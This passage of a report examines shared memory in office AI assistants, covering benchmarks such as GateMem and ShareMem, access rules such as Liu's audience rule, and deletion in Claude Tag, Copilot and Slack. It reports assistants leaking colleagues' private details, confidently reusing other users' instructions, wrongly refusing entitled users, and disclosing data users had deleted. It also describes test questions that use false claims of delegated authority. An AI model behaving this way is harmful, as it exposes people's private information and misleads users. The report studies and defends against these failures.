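These rates are high partly because of how the researchers built the test. They wrote the instructions by hand, paired them with related tasks, and kept only tasks that the agent solved correctly without the earlier request. All the runs used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The experiment shows that contamination happens easily when two colleagues' work overlaps, but an ordinary week would have far fewer overlaps.

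How often an instruction carried over also depended on its kind. In Slack, a user's definition of a term carried over in 83.3% of runs and a way of working in 66.7%, but a rule for processing or formatting data in only 20%. Yang, Li and colleagues suggest the last rate was low because formatting rules rarely make a plain-text message wrong. In the hospital databases, where the agent calculated its answers, such rules carried over in more than two thirds of runs.

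The researchers also tried cleaning each interaction before it entered the shared memory. A language model rewrote the interaction to keep the facts and useful steps while removing personal preferences and local definitions. If it couldn't separate them, it saved nothing. In Slack, this reduced contamination from 57% to 6%. It worked less well on the hospital databases, where contamination fell from 71% to 33% on eICU and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. There, the rewriting removed the sentence that stated a rule but left the code that applied it, and the agent copied the code.

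Office agents can have the same problem with saved formulas, database queries and report templates. Deleting the note defining "last year" as the past 12 months does nothing if the agent keeps a spreadsheet formula that adds up the past 12 months. Instructions about a whole way of working were the hardest to remove because they shaped every part of the code rather than a single line.

The person who receives a contaminated answer often can't tell. Before cleaning, 98% of the failures on eICU and 59% of those on MIMIC-III were confident wrong answers. In the other MIMIC-III failures, the agent produced no answer, which warned the user that something had gone wrong. Someone who learns a colleague's diagnosis from an agent will probably notice the mistake, but an analyst probably won't notice that a total covers the wrong 12 months.

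Yang, Li and colleagues suggest recording which user and task each item came from, and checking that it still applies before reusing it for someone else. For the Acme figures, the note could read "In Lee's renewal reports, 'last year' means the past 12 months". The agent could then tell the analyst which period it had used, or ask which one they wanted.

### Testing a memory shared by a whole office

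A test of shared memory has to measure usefulness as well as leaks, because a system could prevent every leak by refusing to answer, which would make it useless. *GateMem* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures both. The researchers wrote its 91 long episodes with help from a language model and set them in hospitals, offices, schools and universities, and households. In the episodes, people post messages, correct earlier facts, gain or lose access, and ask the assistant to delete things.

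At 2,218 hidden checkpoints, someone in the episode asks the assistant a question. The model receives the person's identity and role and the access policy, but no hint of what the question tests. The office part has 17 episodes, averaging 241 messages and about 18 people each, and 547 checkpoints of three kinds:

- 154 test utility, the share of legitimate questions that the assistant answers completely and correctly.
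- 171 test access control. A violation is an answer that reveals protected information to someone who shouldn't have it.
- 222 test forgetting. A failure is an answer that reveals or confirms something a person had asked the assistant to delete.

The overall score multiplies the three results:

score = utility × (1 − access violations) × (1 − forgetting failures)

Because the overall score multiplies its parts, an assistant that constantly leaks information or fails to give useful answers scores low even if it does well on the other parts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, given the full history of the office episodes, answered 88.3% of legitimate questions but scored 9.6 because it failed more than 60% of the access tests and more than 60% of the forgetting tests.

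Ren and colleagues compared seven memory designs. These are the office results with GPT-5.4, in percent:

| Design | What the model receives | Utility | Access violations | Forgetting failures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | The conversation so far | 89.6 | 33.9 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| Plain retrieval | The 20 most relevant messages | 74.0 | 29.8 | 9.5 | 47.0 |
| Policy-aware retrieval | Up to 20 messages, filtered by who is asking and the access rules | 76.0 | 19.9 | 6.3 | 57.0 |
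| A-Mem | Notes linked to one another | 79.2 | 31.0 | 11.7 | 48.3 |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from the messages | 40.3 | 16.4 | 14.4 | 28.8 |
| REMem, repeated search | Entries from a graph of events and facts | 59.7 | 28.6 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
| REMem, single search | Entries from the same kind of graph | 58.6 | 29.6 | 6.9 | 38.4 |

Full history scores 56.5%, although multiplying the rounded figures (0.896 × 0.661 × 0.955) gives 56.6%. Policy-aware retrieval scores 57.0% (0.760 × 0.801 × 0.937). With 17 episodes, a gap of half a point is too small to choose between them.

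The two designs score almost the same, but full history answers more questions and policy-aware retrieval leaks less. Full history answered 138 of the 154 legitimate questions and leaked in 58 of the 171 access tests, while policy-aware retrieval answered 117 and leaked in 34. Switching from full history to policy-aware retrieval would have prevented 24 leaks and lost 21 good answers. The assistant would also have brought back 14 deleted items instead of 10. Most people would accept the lost answers if the leaks concerned medical leave, but full history would be better for a team that shares nothing more sensitive than meeting room bookings.

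Full history does well because the model has all the evidence, including the latest correction to a fact, but the model also has everything it is supposed to withhold. Policy-aware retrieval keeps some protected messages from the model, but its filter can also remove messages that the person asking is allowed to see. In a hospital example, GPT-4o-mini with policy-aware retrieval told a pharmacist that they had no access to a patient's current medication list, although they were entitled to see it.

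The ranking changes with the setting and the model. With GPT-5.4, full history scored far higher than policy-aware retrieval in the other three settings (80.1 to 31.8 in hospitals, for example). With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full history also scored higher in the office, by 67.9 to 58.5. But full history may not be an option for a real company. The benchmark gave the model at most the latest 300 messages, which covers a typical episode, but a busy workplace could produce that many in a morning.

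None of the designs controlled access well. Across the six models tested, the lowest rate of access violations in the office was 15.8%, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with policy-aware retrieval. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had the fewest violations, but it answered only two fifths of the legitimate questions, so it may have leaked less mainly because it retrieved less.

In many of the questions, people deliberately tried to get more information than they should, for example by claiming that someone else had delegated authority to them. The violation rates therefore don't predict what happens when colleagues ask ordinary questions. Even so, the failures often looked innocent. In one hospital case with GPT-4o-mini, a patient's relative asked whether a chart was for dermatology or for a sexually transmitted infection. With A-Mem, the assistant chose to give a redacted answer, but it still linked the patient to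 the infection chart.

### What colleagues gain from sharing

Given these results, an organisation might prefer to give every employee a separate memory, but then employees' agents couldn't learn from one another. If Dana's agent had worked out how to get a renewal through Acme's ordering portal, Lee's agent would have to work it out again.

*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a system designed to keep this benefit while avoiding contamination. Each person's agent has one store for preferences and another for experience, meaning reusable ways of doing a task. Only experience goes into the shared pool, after a language model replaces personal details with reminders to look them up. For example, "Name variables the way Dana likes" would become something like "check how this user names variables". When Lee's agent uses the procedure, it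 gets the missing detail from Lee's own preferences and can't search anyone else's.

ShareMem improved average results on three benchmarks with all four models tested. The benchmarks covered web navigation, personal services such as deliveries and travel, and coding over many sessions. These are the scores for Qwen 3.6-27B, out of 100:

| Memory available | Web navigation | Personal services | Coding |
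|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| The user's own preferences | not tested | 26.9 | 59.8 |
| The user's own preferences and experience | 43.1 (experience only) | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| The same, plus other users' experience (ShareMem) | 47.2 | 29.1 | 69.3 |
| The same, plus other users' preferences | not tested | 25.9 | 67.4 |

Depending on the model, ShareMem scored 2.35 to 4.10 points higher than each user's own memory in web navigation, 1.25 to 2.46 points higher in personal services, and 0.16 to 2.91 points higher in coding. These gains are modest, and in personal services and coding, remembering the user's own preferences raised scores far more than anything learned from other people. An organisation that keeps memories separate therefore loses relatively little on tasks like these.

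Sharing helps most when an employee is new to a task. In the main web test, sharing added 4.10 points for Qwen when the user being helped had no experience of the site but another user did. The gain fell to 1.30 points when Hu and colleagues arranged the data so that users had relevant experience for about half the tasks, and it disappeared when they had experience for nearly all of them. Lee, who has just taken over Acme, would benefit much more than Dana.

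The quality of the shared experience also mattered. The web test normally built its experience from human demonstrations. When Hu and colleagues replaced these with the agent's own attempts, including failed ones, ShareMem's score fell by 5.90 points, to almost the same score as separate memories. A company that pools everything its agents try, without checking what worked, could lose most of the benefit of sharing.

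The last row of the table shows the effect of sharing preferences as well. The system labelled each preference with its owner, told the model to treat other people's preferences only as weak hints, and reserved seven of the ten places in the context for the current user's own. Average results were still worse than ShareMem's for every model. Without the reserved places, fewer than two of the ten preferences on average belonged to the current user.

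Hu and colleagues also checked failed tasks in which the model had seen other users' preferences. In personal services, they confirmed that the model had wrongly used someone else's preference in 235 of 6,809 failures, or 3.45%. In coding, the figure ranged from 0.33% for DeepSeek's model to 10.69% for Google's Gemma. The rate across all tasks would be lower, since these are shares of failures, but the strict check probably missed some cases. Labelling was evidently less dependable for preferences than for logins, perhaps because a colleague's taste in hotels looks more like a useful suggestion than a colleague's password does.

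The scores measure task success, so they don't show whether personal details entered the shared pool. A language model decides what to remove, and a procedure such as "when the account owner is on medical leave, send renewals to Lee" could reveal Dana's medical leave. ShareMem also divides memory into procedures and preferences, but much of what people in an office want to share is neither. For example, "Lee owns the Acme renewal until March" is a fact about a colleague that many but not all people need, and the client should hear only part of it.

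## Checking who is present before memory reaches the model

Ordinary software can control who receives a fact like Lee's new responsibility for Acme, without relying on the model's judgement. Before each call, the program that assembles the context looks up who will read the answer and leaves out every memory they aren't allowed to see. *Who Remembers What?* says that low leakage in its own experiment doesn't justify running shared memory without access control, so good test results are no reason to skip this step.

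The program needs a record of who may see each memory. Designers have tried recording an owner's name, a set of permissions, or the people who were present when the agent learned the fact.

### Why filtering the answer comes too late

A company could instead let the model read everything and then check what it writes. For the team lead's email to Acme, a filter would look for Dana's diagnosis in the draft and remove it. In the test by Yang, Yang and colleagues, a second model that checked drafts stopped nearly all disclosures.

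But the filter checks only the final wording. By then the model has read the diagnosis and may have copied it into a memory note or a search sent to another service. The model may also use the diagnosis without mentioning it. If an agent reads that Dana is having surgery and leaves Dana off the staffing list for an April project, the list contains nothing to redact. *Authorization Before Context* adds that grading the answers can't reveal this kind of exposure, because a model can give an acceptable answer even when its context contains forbidden information.

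*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) compares defences applied at different points when an agent still receives memories that someone has withdrawn. The researchers switched off a filter in the memory system Mem0 so that the withdrawn record came first in every search. With no other defence, agents chose an unsafe action in 42.1% of 810 trials. This rate fell to 36.0% with an instruction in the prompt, 17.2% with a check on the output, and zero when the withdrawn records were removed before the model read them.

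### Separate stores and name tags

The simplest check outside the model is to give each person a separate store. This was the only method that So and colleagues found to keep other people's logins out entirely. But separate stores lose facts that several people learned together. Suppose Alice tells a group, including Bob, that the Acme review has moved to Thursday, and the agent files this under Alice. When Bob later asks the agent about the review privately, it can't find the date, even though he was there when Alice announced it. The system could save a copy for everyone present, but then any correction has to be made in every copy.

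With ownership tags, the system keeps all notes in one store and labels each with the speaker's name. Suppose Alice also tells the manager privately that she is interviewing for another job. The system tags both notes "Alice". If Bob can see only notes tagged "Bob", he loses the review date, but if he can also see Alice's notes, he learns about the interview. No setting gives the right result, because the tags don't record who was listening.

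### Permissions for people, agents and tools

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, use two sets of permissions, both of which can change over time. One lists which people may use which agents. The other lists which agents may use which resources, such as a database. Each memory carries a permanent record of the agents and resources that produced it. When person *u* asks agent *a* a question at time *t*, the system can admit memory *m* only if

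A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A(m) and R(m) are the sets of agents and resources that contributed to memory m. A(u, t) is the set of agents that person u may use at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may use at that time. So the person must have access to every agent that contributed to the memory, and agent a must have access to every resource that did.

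Suppose an HR agent used the absence database to write a note about Dana. Lee can't use the HR agent, so the note never reaches Lee. If the company later revokes an agent's access to the database, that agent also loses every memory drawn from the database, without anyone having to search for copies.

These permissions work less well for information that people tell the assistant. If the team lead tells the company's general assistant that Dana is on medical leave, the whole company meets both conditions, because everyone may use that assistant and no restricted database was involved. The design has a private tier for such memories, visible only to the person who contributed them, but something has to decide which memories belong there. In the experiments, a language model rewrote memories before storage under instructions to redact, anonymise or paraphrase them, and Rezazadeh and colleagues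 acknowledge that models may occasionally breach the policy. *AIM* (2026), a later system, enforces access in the search index but also relies on automatic classification of what is private. If the classifier wrongly marks Dana's leave as shareable, the index will let other people retrieve it.

In one test by Rezazadeh and colleagues, five users asked questions about news articles. When half the questions overlapped, shared memory cut calls to knowledge bases and other tools by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, the researchers granted and withdrew permissions between rounds, and users reached only the agents and resources they were allowed to use at the time. Neither test measured whether shared memories contained colleagues' private information.

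Companies can often reuse documents' existing permissions. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization* explains how to check them so that a search returns only documents the user may open. A remembered remark has no such permissions until a person or a rule assigns them.

### Admission by audience

In *Authorization Before Context* (August 2026), the independent researcher Sibo Liu proposed taking the permissions from the conversation itself. A month later, in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Liu (2026) added rules for summaries and a much larger test.

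When the system saves a memory, it records everyone who was present, according to the channel's membership or the message's senders and recipients. Before each answer, it finds out who is present now. It admits the memory only if all of those people belong to its recorded audience:

V(C) ⊆ Aud(m)

Here C is one turn of a conversation, V(C) is the set of people who can see that turn, and Aud(m) is the audience recorded for memory *m*.

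Liu designed the rule for a personal agent that talks to other people on its owner's behalf, so the owner belongs to every conversation and every audience. With an owner, Alice and Bob, the rule works like this:

| Memory | Recorded audience | Owner alone | Owner and Alice | Owner and Bob | All three | Viewers uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Acme review is on Thursday | Owner, Alice, Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
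| Alice is interviewing for another job | Owner, Alice | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The office is closed on Friday | Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bob can recall the review date in a one-to-one conversation, which a tag with Alice's name couldn't safely allow. The interview stays out of the group conversation even if Alice asks about it, because Bob would also read the answer. If the system checked only the asker, and the lead asked in the team channel when Dana was coming back, it would confirm that the lead may read Dana's emails and then post an answer drawn from them to the whole team.

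Liu calls the resulting pattern one-way confinement. A fact can move from a large group into a smaller conversation among some of its members, but never from a small group into a larger one. Adding someone to a conversation can only reduce what the agent remembers there. The wording of a message can't change its audience, so a planted note that reads "share this with everyone" still reaches only people who were present when the agent recorded it.

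If the evidence about who is present is missing, out of date or contradictory, the system gives the model only public memories, because anyone might be watching. It also doesn't save a memory if it can't establish the audience. When someone looks up a name directly, the system replies "not found" both when it has no matching memory and when it has one the viewers aren't allowed to see. Copilot's reply about Project Bunny, by contrast, confirmed that a confidential email existed.

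Liu's public memories are open to anyone, including strangers, but a public Slack channel is usually open only to employees. A company adopting the rule should therefore set the audience for the channel's notes to "all staff". Otherwise the agent could use them in a conversation with a client.

### Summaries and approved exceptions

When the system derives a memory from several others, Liu has it write a separate entry for each audience where it can. If the entry can't be split, its audience is the intersection of its sources' audiences, meaning only the people who belong to all of them:

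Aud(summary) = Aud(source 1) ∩ Aud(source 2) ∩ …

Suppose a summary draws on a meeting between the lead, Dana and Lee, and on a chat between the lead, Lee and someone in finance. The summary is labelled so that only the lead and Lee, who were in both conversations, may see it. In eight test cases, entries labelled this way were always available to entitled readers, although they came first in the search only four times. Under a blanket ban on such entries, none were available.

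The system withholds a summary if it has lost track of a source, which can remove useful information. The agent described in *Authorization Before Context* automatically wrote profiles of people and projects without recording where each statement came from, so it withheld those profiles from everyone except the owner. Many office products write similar profiles, and their vendors would have to record the source of each statement before they could apply this rule.

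A person with the right authority can also approve one memory for one additional group. Liu calls this a grant and keeps it separate from the original audience. If the owner approves the note about Alice's interview for a conversation with Bob, the agent may use it with Bob alone but not when Alice is also there, because she might not know that Bob knows. Grants have no effect on new summaries, so withdrawing a grant doesn't leave behind summaries that depended on it.

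### A test on 10,000 invented histories

Liu generated 10,000 histories of conversations among several people. Each history had six questions for the agent, with up to eight similar facts about other people that could fill the five places in the context. Liu built the rule into two separate databases and compared them with four other designs.

| Design | Contexts containing a forbidden memory | Permitted evidence found |
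|---|---|---|
| Search by relevance, with no access check | 82% | 67.4% |
| A separate memory for each session | None | 74.0% |
| Find the 20 most relevant memories, then remove forbidden ones | None | 97.2% |
| Keep a list for each person of what they may see, and check every viewer's list | None | 97.2% |
| Audience rule, in either database | None | 97.2% |

None of the 200,000 contexts assembled by the two databases contained a forbidden memory. This follows from the rule, so the result mainly confirms that the code applied the rule correctly on the paths tested. The 82% figure depends on how many forbidden facts Liu planted, and it isn't an estimate of how often office agents leak.

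The last column is more informative because it shows that the access check helped find memories people were entitled to, when a strict check could easily have hidden them. On questions about a fact that had changed, the search with no access check found 97.4% of the permitted evidence when there were no competing facts about other people, but only 61.6% when there were eight. The audience rule stayed at 97.4% because forbidden memories never took up the five places. The designs that tied with it apply the same policy in a different way, so their equal scores are less surprising.

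Liu also predicted that the rule would reduce the number of answers that gave one person's details as another's. The search with no access check did this in 7 of 9,984 answers, and the searches with either version of the rule never did. The difference was about 0.07 percentage points, but the statistical test Liu had chosen in advance couldn't confirm a difference below about 0.17 points, so the study didn't establish this prediction or the overall one that depended on it. A simpler test that Liu hadn't planned did favour the rule.

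One generator produced all the histories, and AI models graded the answers that needed judgement. Liu also tried 2,549 questions from three existing sets of conversations. Every design found the same evidence in those conversations, but they contained no competing secrets.

A small trial in an existing personal agent gives a better idea of how often the check blocks answers it should allow. AI reviewers marked 195 of the agent's 210 answers correct. In the other 15, the agent declined to answer when it should have. Five of those came from a case in which someone had approved wider access to a private memory, so exceptions may need more work than the rule.

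### Filtering before the search ranks anything

In Liu's test, it worked to remove forbidden memories after the search, because the search returned 20 candidates and at most eight were competing facts. In a large company, 20 forbidden notes about Acme could outrank the one that Lee is allowed to see, and the filter would then leave nothing. Filtering first avoids this. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) points out that removing forbidden memories before ranking can't push a permitted one down the list if the labels are correct.

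Late filtering can also let private information affect results without being shown. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a fault in a memory system called Engram. One ranking step counted links between Alice's notes and Bob's before the access filter removed Bob's. Alice saw only her own notes, but their order and scores depended on what Bob had written. The developers fixed this by removing Bob's notes before that step. Liu's design has a milder version of the same problem, because text a user isn't allowed to see can still affect the shared search statistics.

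The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a study by Namboothiri in which retrieving first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of basic queries. This seems to conflict with Liu's result, where the late filter let nothing through, probably because the two studies counted different things. Liu counted only what reached the model that writes the answer, whereas Namboothiri argues that the check should come before any learned component, which would include a ranking model.

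Checking every candidate first may be slow. Liu's prototypes took a median of 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to search 134 memories on a laptop that was also running other software. Searching a company's mail would need a much faster method, and Liu didn't test one at that scale.

### When people join, leave or need an exception

An agent shared by a team has no single owner, and the people in its channels keep changing. Claude Tag attaches notes to a channel, so anyone currently in the channel can use them. Liu's rule instead attaches each memory to the people who were present when the agent recorded it, so the two designs can give opposite results when someone joins the channel later.

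Suppose Priya joins Dana's private team channel in February. The audience for the January notes doesn't include her, but she can now read every reply in the channel. Under Liu's rule, the agent can't use any of those notes there, even when Lee asks, so Lee would have to ask in a smaller conversation. With Claude Tag, Priya can ask for all the notes as soon as she joins, including any that mention medical leave.

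New members of a private Slack channel can usually scroll back through its messages, so Liu's rule protects Dana less than it seems. Priya would still have to look through them to find the reason for Dana's absence. As a reasonable compromise, whoever invites Priya could review the notes first, approving the ones about accounts and deleting the reason for the absence.

Exact lists of people work badly for notes meant for the whole company. A note saved for all staff in January would leave out everyone hired in February, and the agent couldn't use it in any conversation that included one of them. It makes more sense to store "all staff" as a group and look up its members each time. New hires will then have access to notes saved before they joined, so the company should use such groups only for information that any employee may see.

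Claude Tag comes closest to Liu's check when the newcomer is a guest from outside the company. If an administrator has chosen the "Channel only" setting, Claude restarts an ongoing conversation with narrower access when an employee next sends a message. The restart matters because the old context may already hold workspace notes or search results, which a check on new memories would miss. Claude also stops searching the workspace while a guest is present, even on the most permissive setting, but the channel's own notes stay available to the guest.

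If a public channel becomes private, both designs leave earlier information widely available. Under Liu's rule, a note keeps the audience it had when the agent saved it. In Claude Tag, the channel's own notes stay with the channel, but Anthropic says that workspace notes Claude saved from the channel remain in the workspace until an owner deletes them. This is fine if the team only wants privacy for future discussions. If the team made the channel private because someone had posted about Dana's health, somebody also has to find and remove what the agent already saved.

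The designs differ more when a private channel becomes public. Claude Tag keeps using the old notes there, while Liu's rule would exclude them from any conversation that included anyone outside the original audience.

Liu proposes deleting anyone who leaves the company from every stored audience and grant. This can't expose anything to the people who remain, and it takes effect from the next call to the model, although Liu didn't test it. It doesn't remove memories that describe the person who left, so if Dana resigned, the note about medical leave would still be available to the rest of the team. In Claude Tag, deleting a member's account on a business plan doesn't delete the notes and transcripts from that person's direct messages with Claude, according to Anthropic.

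A departure can also cut the company off from information it needs. If the team lead leaves, the replacement belongs to none of the recorded audiences because they weren't present for any earlier conversation. If only the lead and Dana knew a fact, and both leave, nobody can retrieve it. Liu's personal agent doesn't have this problem because its owner belongs to every audience. A team agent would need a handover process in which someone reviews old memories and approves the ones the new lead should have.

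The department head may need Dana's return date to arrange cover, but wasn't in the channel when the lead posted it. The audience rule excludes the message despite the head's seniority. A grant could release the whole message, but that would also reveal that the leave is medical. The lead could instead approve a separate fact, "Dana is away until March", for the department head alone. Liu requires an authenticated decision about each item but doesn't settle who in a company should make it. The lead seems suitable to decide about dates and assignments, and Dana about anything related to health.

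A role-based permission would be quicker here, because the company could let department heads see absence dates. It may be the better choice for routine needs like this, provided the system stores dates separately from medical reasons. The company could then use the audience rule for everything no role clearly covers.

### What the rule can't do

The audience rule depends on knowing who is there. Liu tested seven kinds of faulty identity evidence, such as missing or conflicting accounts:

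| What the system did when unsure | Forbidden memories exposed | Permitted memories lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carried on despite the doubt | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Used only public memories | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Held new memories back until someone confirmed the identities | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Kept new memories for the owner alone until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

The numbers are small, but each of the safer policies withheld information from people entitled to it. These policies also work only when the system can detect that something is wrong. If four people join a video call from one meeting room, the software may list a single participant. An agent that answers on the room's screen would then check one person's access but show the answer to all four. Liu's guarantee doesn't cover mistakes like this, or forged identities.

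Under this rule, the agent can also withhold things people already know. If Alice mentions the interview to Bob over lunch, the agent has no record of it and will keep the note from Bob. Liu accepts this because guessing who already knows a fact would mean judging its content, and a wrong guess would leak it. Splitting messages reduces the problem, since a handover note posted in a wider channel gets the wider audience.

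Like an ownership filter, the rule doesn't protect information that reaches the model without being checked. In a shared-memory service that Liu cites, fetching a record by its identifier bypassed an access restriction. A live mailbox search could also bypass the rule if the company checked only stored memories.

The rule checks who will receive the information but not what they will use it for, so it offers no protection within the original audience. It can't stop Dana's manager from using the medical reason in an appraisal. If someone in the team channel asks in December why the Acme renewal was late, the agent could bring up Dana's leave in front of the same people who heard about it in January. The only dependable defence is not to store the medical reason.

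The rule also fails to keep the diagnosis out of the email to Acme if the system counts only the people in the current conversation. When the lead asks a personal assistant for a draft in private, the lead is the only viewer, so the assistant is allowed to use everything the lead knows, including the diagnosis. The system could count the Acme contact as a viewer as soon as the lead names them as the recipient. That would keep the diagnosis out of the context, but it would also keep Lee's name out until someone approved it for Acme.

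## Setting how long memory lasts and making deletion work

Suppose the team lead rereads the message about Dana an hour after posting it, realises it reveals a medical matter, and deletes it. The message disappears from the private channel, but any copies agents made may remain.

Few companies will have every copy in this table, but anyone who wants the message gone has to check for each of them:

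| Copy | Who controls it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | The agent's vendor, under the customer's settings | A retention period, if the customer has set one, or deleting all of the channel's data |
| Saved note | Anyone who may edit that memory | Deleting the entry, though older versions may remain |
| Derived summary | The product that wrote it | Deleting the source, if the product tracks it; otherwise someone has to find the summary |
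| Search index | The chat or mail service | An update to the index after the original goes |
| A colleague's personal memory | That colleague, and sometimes an administrator | The colleague deleting it, if they know it exists |
| Answers and emails that repeated it | Whoever posted or received them | Each person deleting their own copy |
| Compliance archive | The legal or compliance team | The archive's own schedule, once no legal hold applies |
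| Backup | The vendor | Age |

Even the original message may survive deletion. An organisation can set Slack to keep every message and track deletions. An organisation that Slack has approved to export all conversations can also delete messages from channels but keep them in its exports. Slack's owner, Salesforce, warns that anything a company has copied to an outside archive for legal searches stays there after Slack deletes it.

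### Deleting a message that Claude Tag has read

In December 2026, Anthropic's rule was still that a message deleted in Slack stays in any transcript that already includes it. According to the August 2026 version of Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, Claude receives no notice when someone deletes a reply or the first message of a thread that already has replies. When someone edits a message, Claude receives the change as a note, and the transcript keeps both versions. The lead should therefore probably edit the message to "Lee has the Acme renewal until March" before deleting it, so that Claude at least learns that the wording has changed.

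The channel's saved note is easier to deal with. Anthropic says anyone in the channel can ask Claude to list what it has saved and tell it to forget an entry. Claude then stops reading that entry, but in August, earlier versions of the channel's memory remained in storage until somebody deleted all of the channel's data. Claude could also save the fact again from a conversation that still contains the original message, so it makes sense to restart the conversation after deleting the entry.

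Transcripts had no automatic expiry in August. By December, Anthropic had added a setting for Enterprise customers that deletes sessions after 30 to 36,500 days (about 100 years) without activity. The setting deletes transcripts but never memory, so a company could choose 30 days and still have a note about Dana's medical leave years later. Transcripts may also outlast the chosen period, because a reaction to a message counts as activity and restarts the count, and deletion can take up to 30 more days once the period ends. With the shortest setting, a transcript could therefore last about 60 days after the last activity, and longer in backups. The setting applies to every channel, and the audit log doesn't record what it deletes.

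Administrators cannot delete the transcript of a single thread. The team could ask Anthropic to do it, or delete everything Claude holds for the channel, including its notes, scheduled tasks and published pages. Deleting everything to remove one sentence would lose a lot in a busy channel, but much less in one used only for handovers.

Several steps people might take after such an incident delete nothing. As of August, these included archiving the channel, removing Claude from it and deactivating a member's Slack account. Turning Claude Tag off also leaves the data in place, and turning it back on brings the old memory back into use.

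### Microsoft 365 Copilot's different rules

Copilot may hold the same fact in several forms, each with its own rule. Microsoft described the first two in May 2026 and set out the rule for communication memory in a notice last updated in February. The last row comes from its guide to retention for AI applications.

| What Copilot keeps | How long it lasts | What deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | Until someone deletes them | The user or an administrator; deleting the chat they came from has no effect |
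| Details inferred from chats with Copilot | Copilot may update or drop them | Deleting every chat that mentioned them, which works within seven days, or switching the feature off, which works after 30 days |
| Communication memory, drawn from mail, chats and meetings | As long as the source is available | Deleting the source |
| Prompts and answers | The organisation's retention period | The retention policy, or the user, unless another policy or a legal hold applies |

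Switching off saved memories stops Copilot from using them but doesn't delete them. An administrator who disables the feature because of a complaint still has to remove what it saved.

Under the rule for communication memory, the summary goes when the message goes. That may not be enough for Dana, because an email to twelve people has twelve copies. If the lead deletes the sent copy, Lee's is still in Lee's inbox, and a summary that Lee's Copilot made from it can presumably stay too. The rule also gives Lee no way to delete only the summary. To remove Dana's leave from Copilot's memory, Lee would have to delete an email that may also contain the terms of the Acme contract.

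A policy to delete prompts and answers after one day can take 16 days to remove them permanently, and compliance staff can still find them during that time. Once the first day has passed, up to seven days can pass before a periodic job moves a message to a hidden holding folder. The message stays there for at least a day, and up to seven more days can pass before the job deletes it permanently.

In May 2026, company retention policies did not apply to Copilot memory, so a company that deleted its Copilot chats after three months would still have the memories drawn from them. Memory actions also left no entries in the audit log. On 21 August, Microsoft (2026) listed a retention feature for memory as in development, with release planned for September.

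Asböck (2026) reported on 4 October, in *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory*, that Purview, Microsoft's compliance service, now offered the feature. Some customers may have received it later, since Redmond (2026), in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory*, expected related changes to Copilot's retention policies in late October.

The Purview feature is meant to preserve memories. When a user edits or deletes one, Purview can keep the earlier version for a set period in a mailbox folder hidden from the user. Current memories still last until the user deletes them. If Lee removes "on medical leave" from a saved memory, Copilot stops using those words, but the company may keep them for longer than it would without the feature.

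### Slack's own AI features

How long Slack keeps an AI output depends on its type. Slack doesn't store the summaries and search answers that users request for themselves. It keeps recaps, which summarise channels a user follows, for 90 days, but deletes a recap early if someone deletes a message used in it. When an automated workflow summarises a public channel and posts the result, the summary becomes an ordinary message or document under the company's retention settings, so deleting an original message doesn't remove the summary.

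Slack is less clear about how long Slackbot's memories last. Users can edit or remove entries, but Slack gives no expiry date in its guide to the feature and doesn't say there that an entry disappears with its source. If Lee deletes a memory about Dana but the message is still in the channel, Slackbot might save it again at its next weekly check. Buyers of Gemini Enterprise should ask how long entries stay in Google's systems after users delete them.

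### What five assistants still knew after deletion

FORGETMENOT, a November 2026 audit by Jarin and colleagues, tested what actually happened when someone deleted a memory in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. The audit covered personal assistants on free accounts, so its results don't show how Microsoft 365 Copilot or Claude Tag would behave.

The researchers invented two people with about 83 personal details each, such as a medical condition, a home address or a job promotion. They gave the details unusual values so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them. In one set of conversations, the user mentioned the details while asking for help with everyday tasks. In the other, the user pasted in text containing phrases such as "remember this" and then asked for help with the text. The study included 3,804 sessions.

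The researchers first looked for storage that users couldn't see. They deleted the chats, left saved memory on, and compared the on-screen list of memories with ChatGPT's answers to questions such as "Do you remember my age?" After the everyday conversations, these questions recovered a larger share of the 83 details than the list showed, by an average of 21 percentage points. The list held 39.8% of the details, but ChatGPT revealed 80.7% by at least one method. A general question, "What do you remember about me?", brought out only 31.3%.

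Jarin and colleagues treat the gap as evidence of hidden memory, but some of the gap could come from chats that the assistants had not fully deleted. Either way, Lee can't rule out a record of Dana's leave by looking at a memory page or asking a general question.

The researchers then deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked again. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the correct detail when the researchers asked for it directly:

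| Assistant | Everyday chats: saved memory kept | Everyday chats: everything deleted | Pasted text: saved memory kept | Pasted text: everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 45.5 | 28.3 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 7.9 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 5.0 |

Replika still revealed 13.4% and 17.8% after deletion. All five assistants revealed something, and the details included health conditions, drug use and sexual orientation.

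Deleting everything from Copilot barely reduced leakage after the everyday chats but removed nearly all of it after the pasted text, which is hard to explain. The test used only two invented people, so one failed or late deletion could change a result a great deal. The 48-hour wait may also have been too short, since Microsoft allows seven days for some deletions in its workplace product. Some of the leaked details, such as relationship status, have few possible values, so an assistant might occasionally guess right. These doubts affect the exact percentages more than the general finding, and in GateMem's simulated offices some answers also revealed deleted information.

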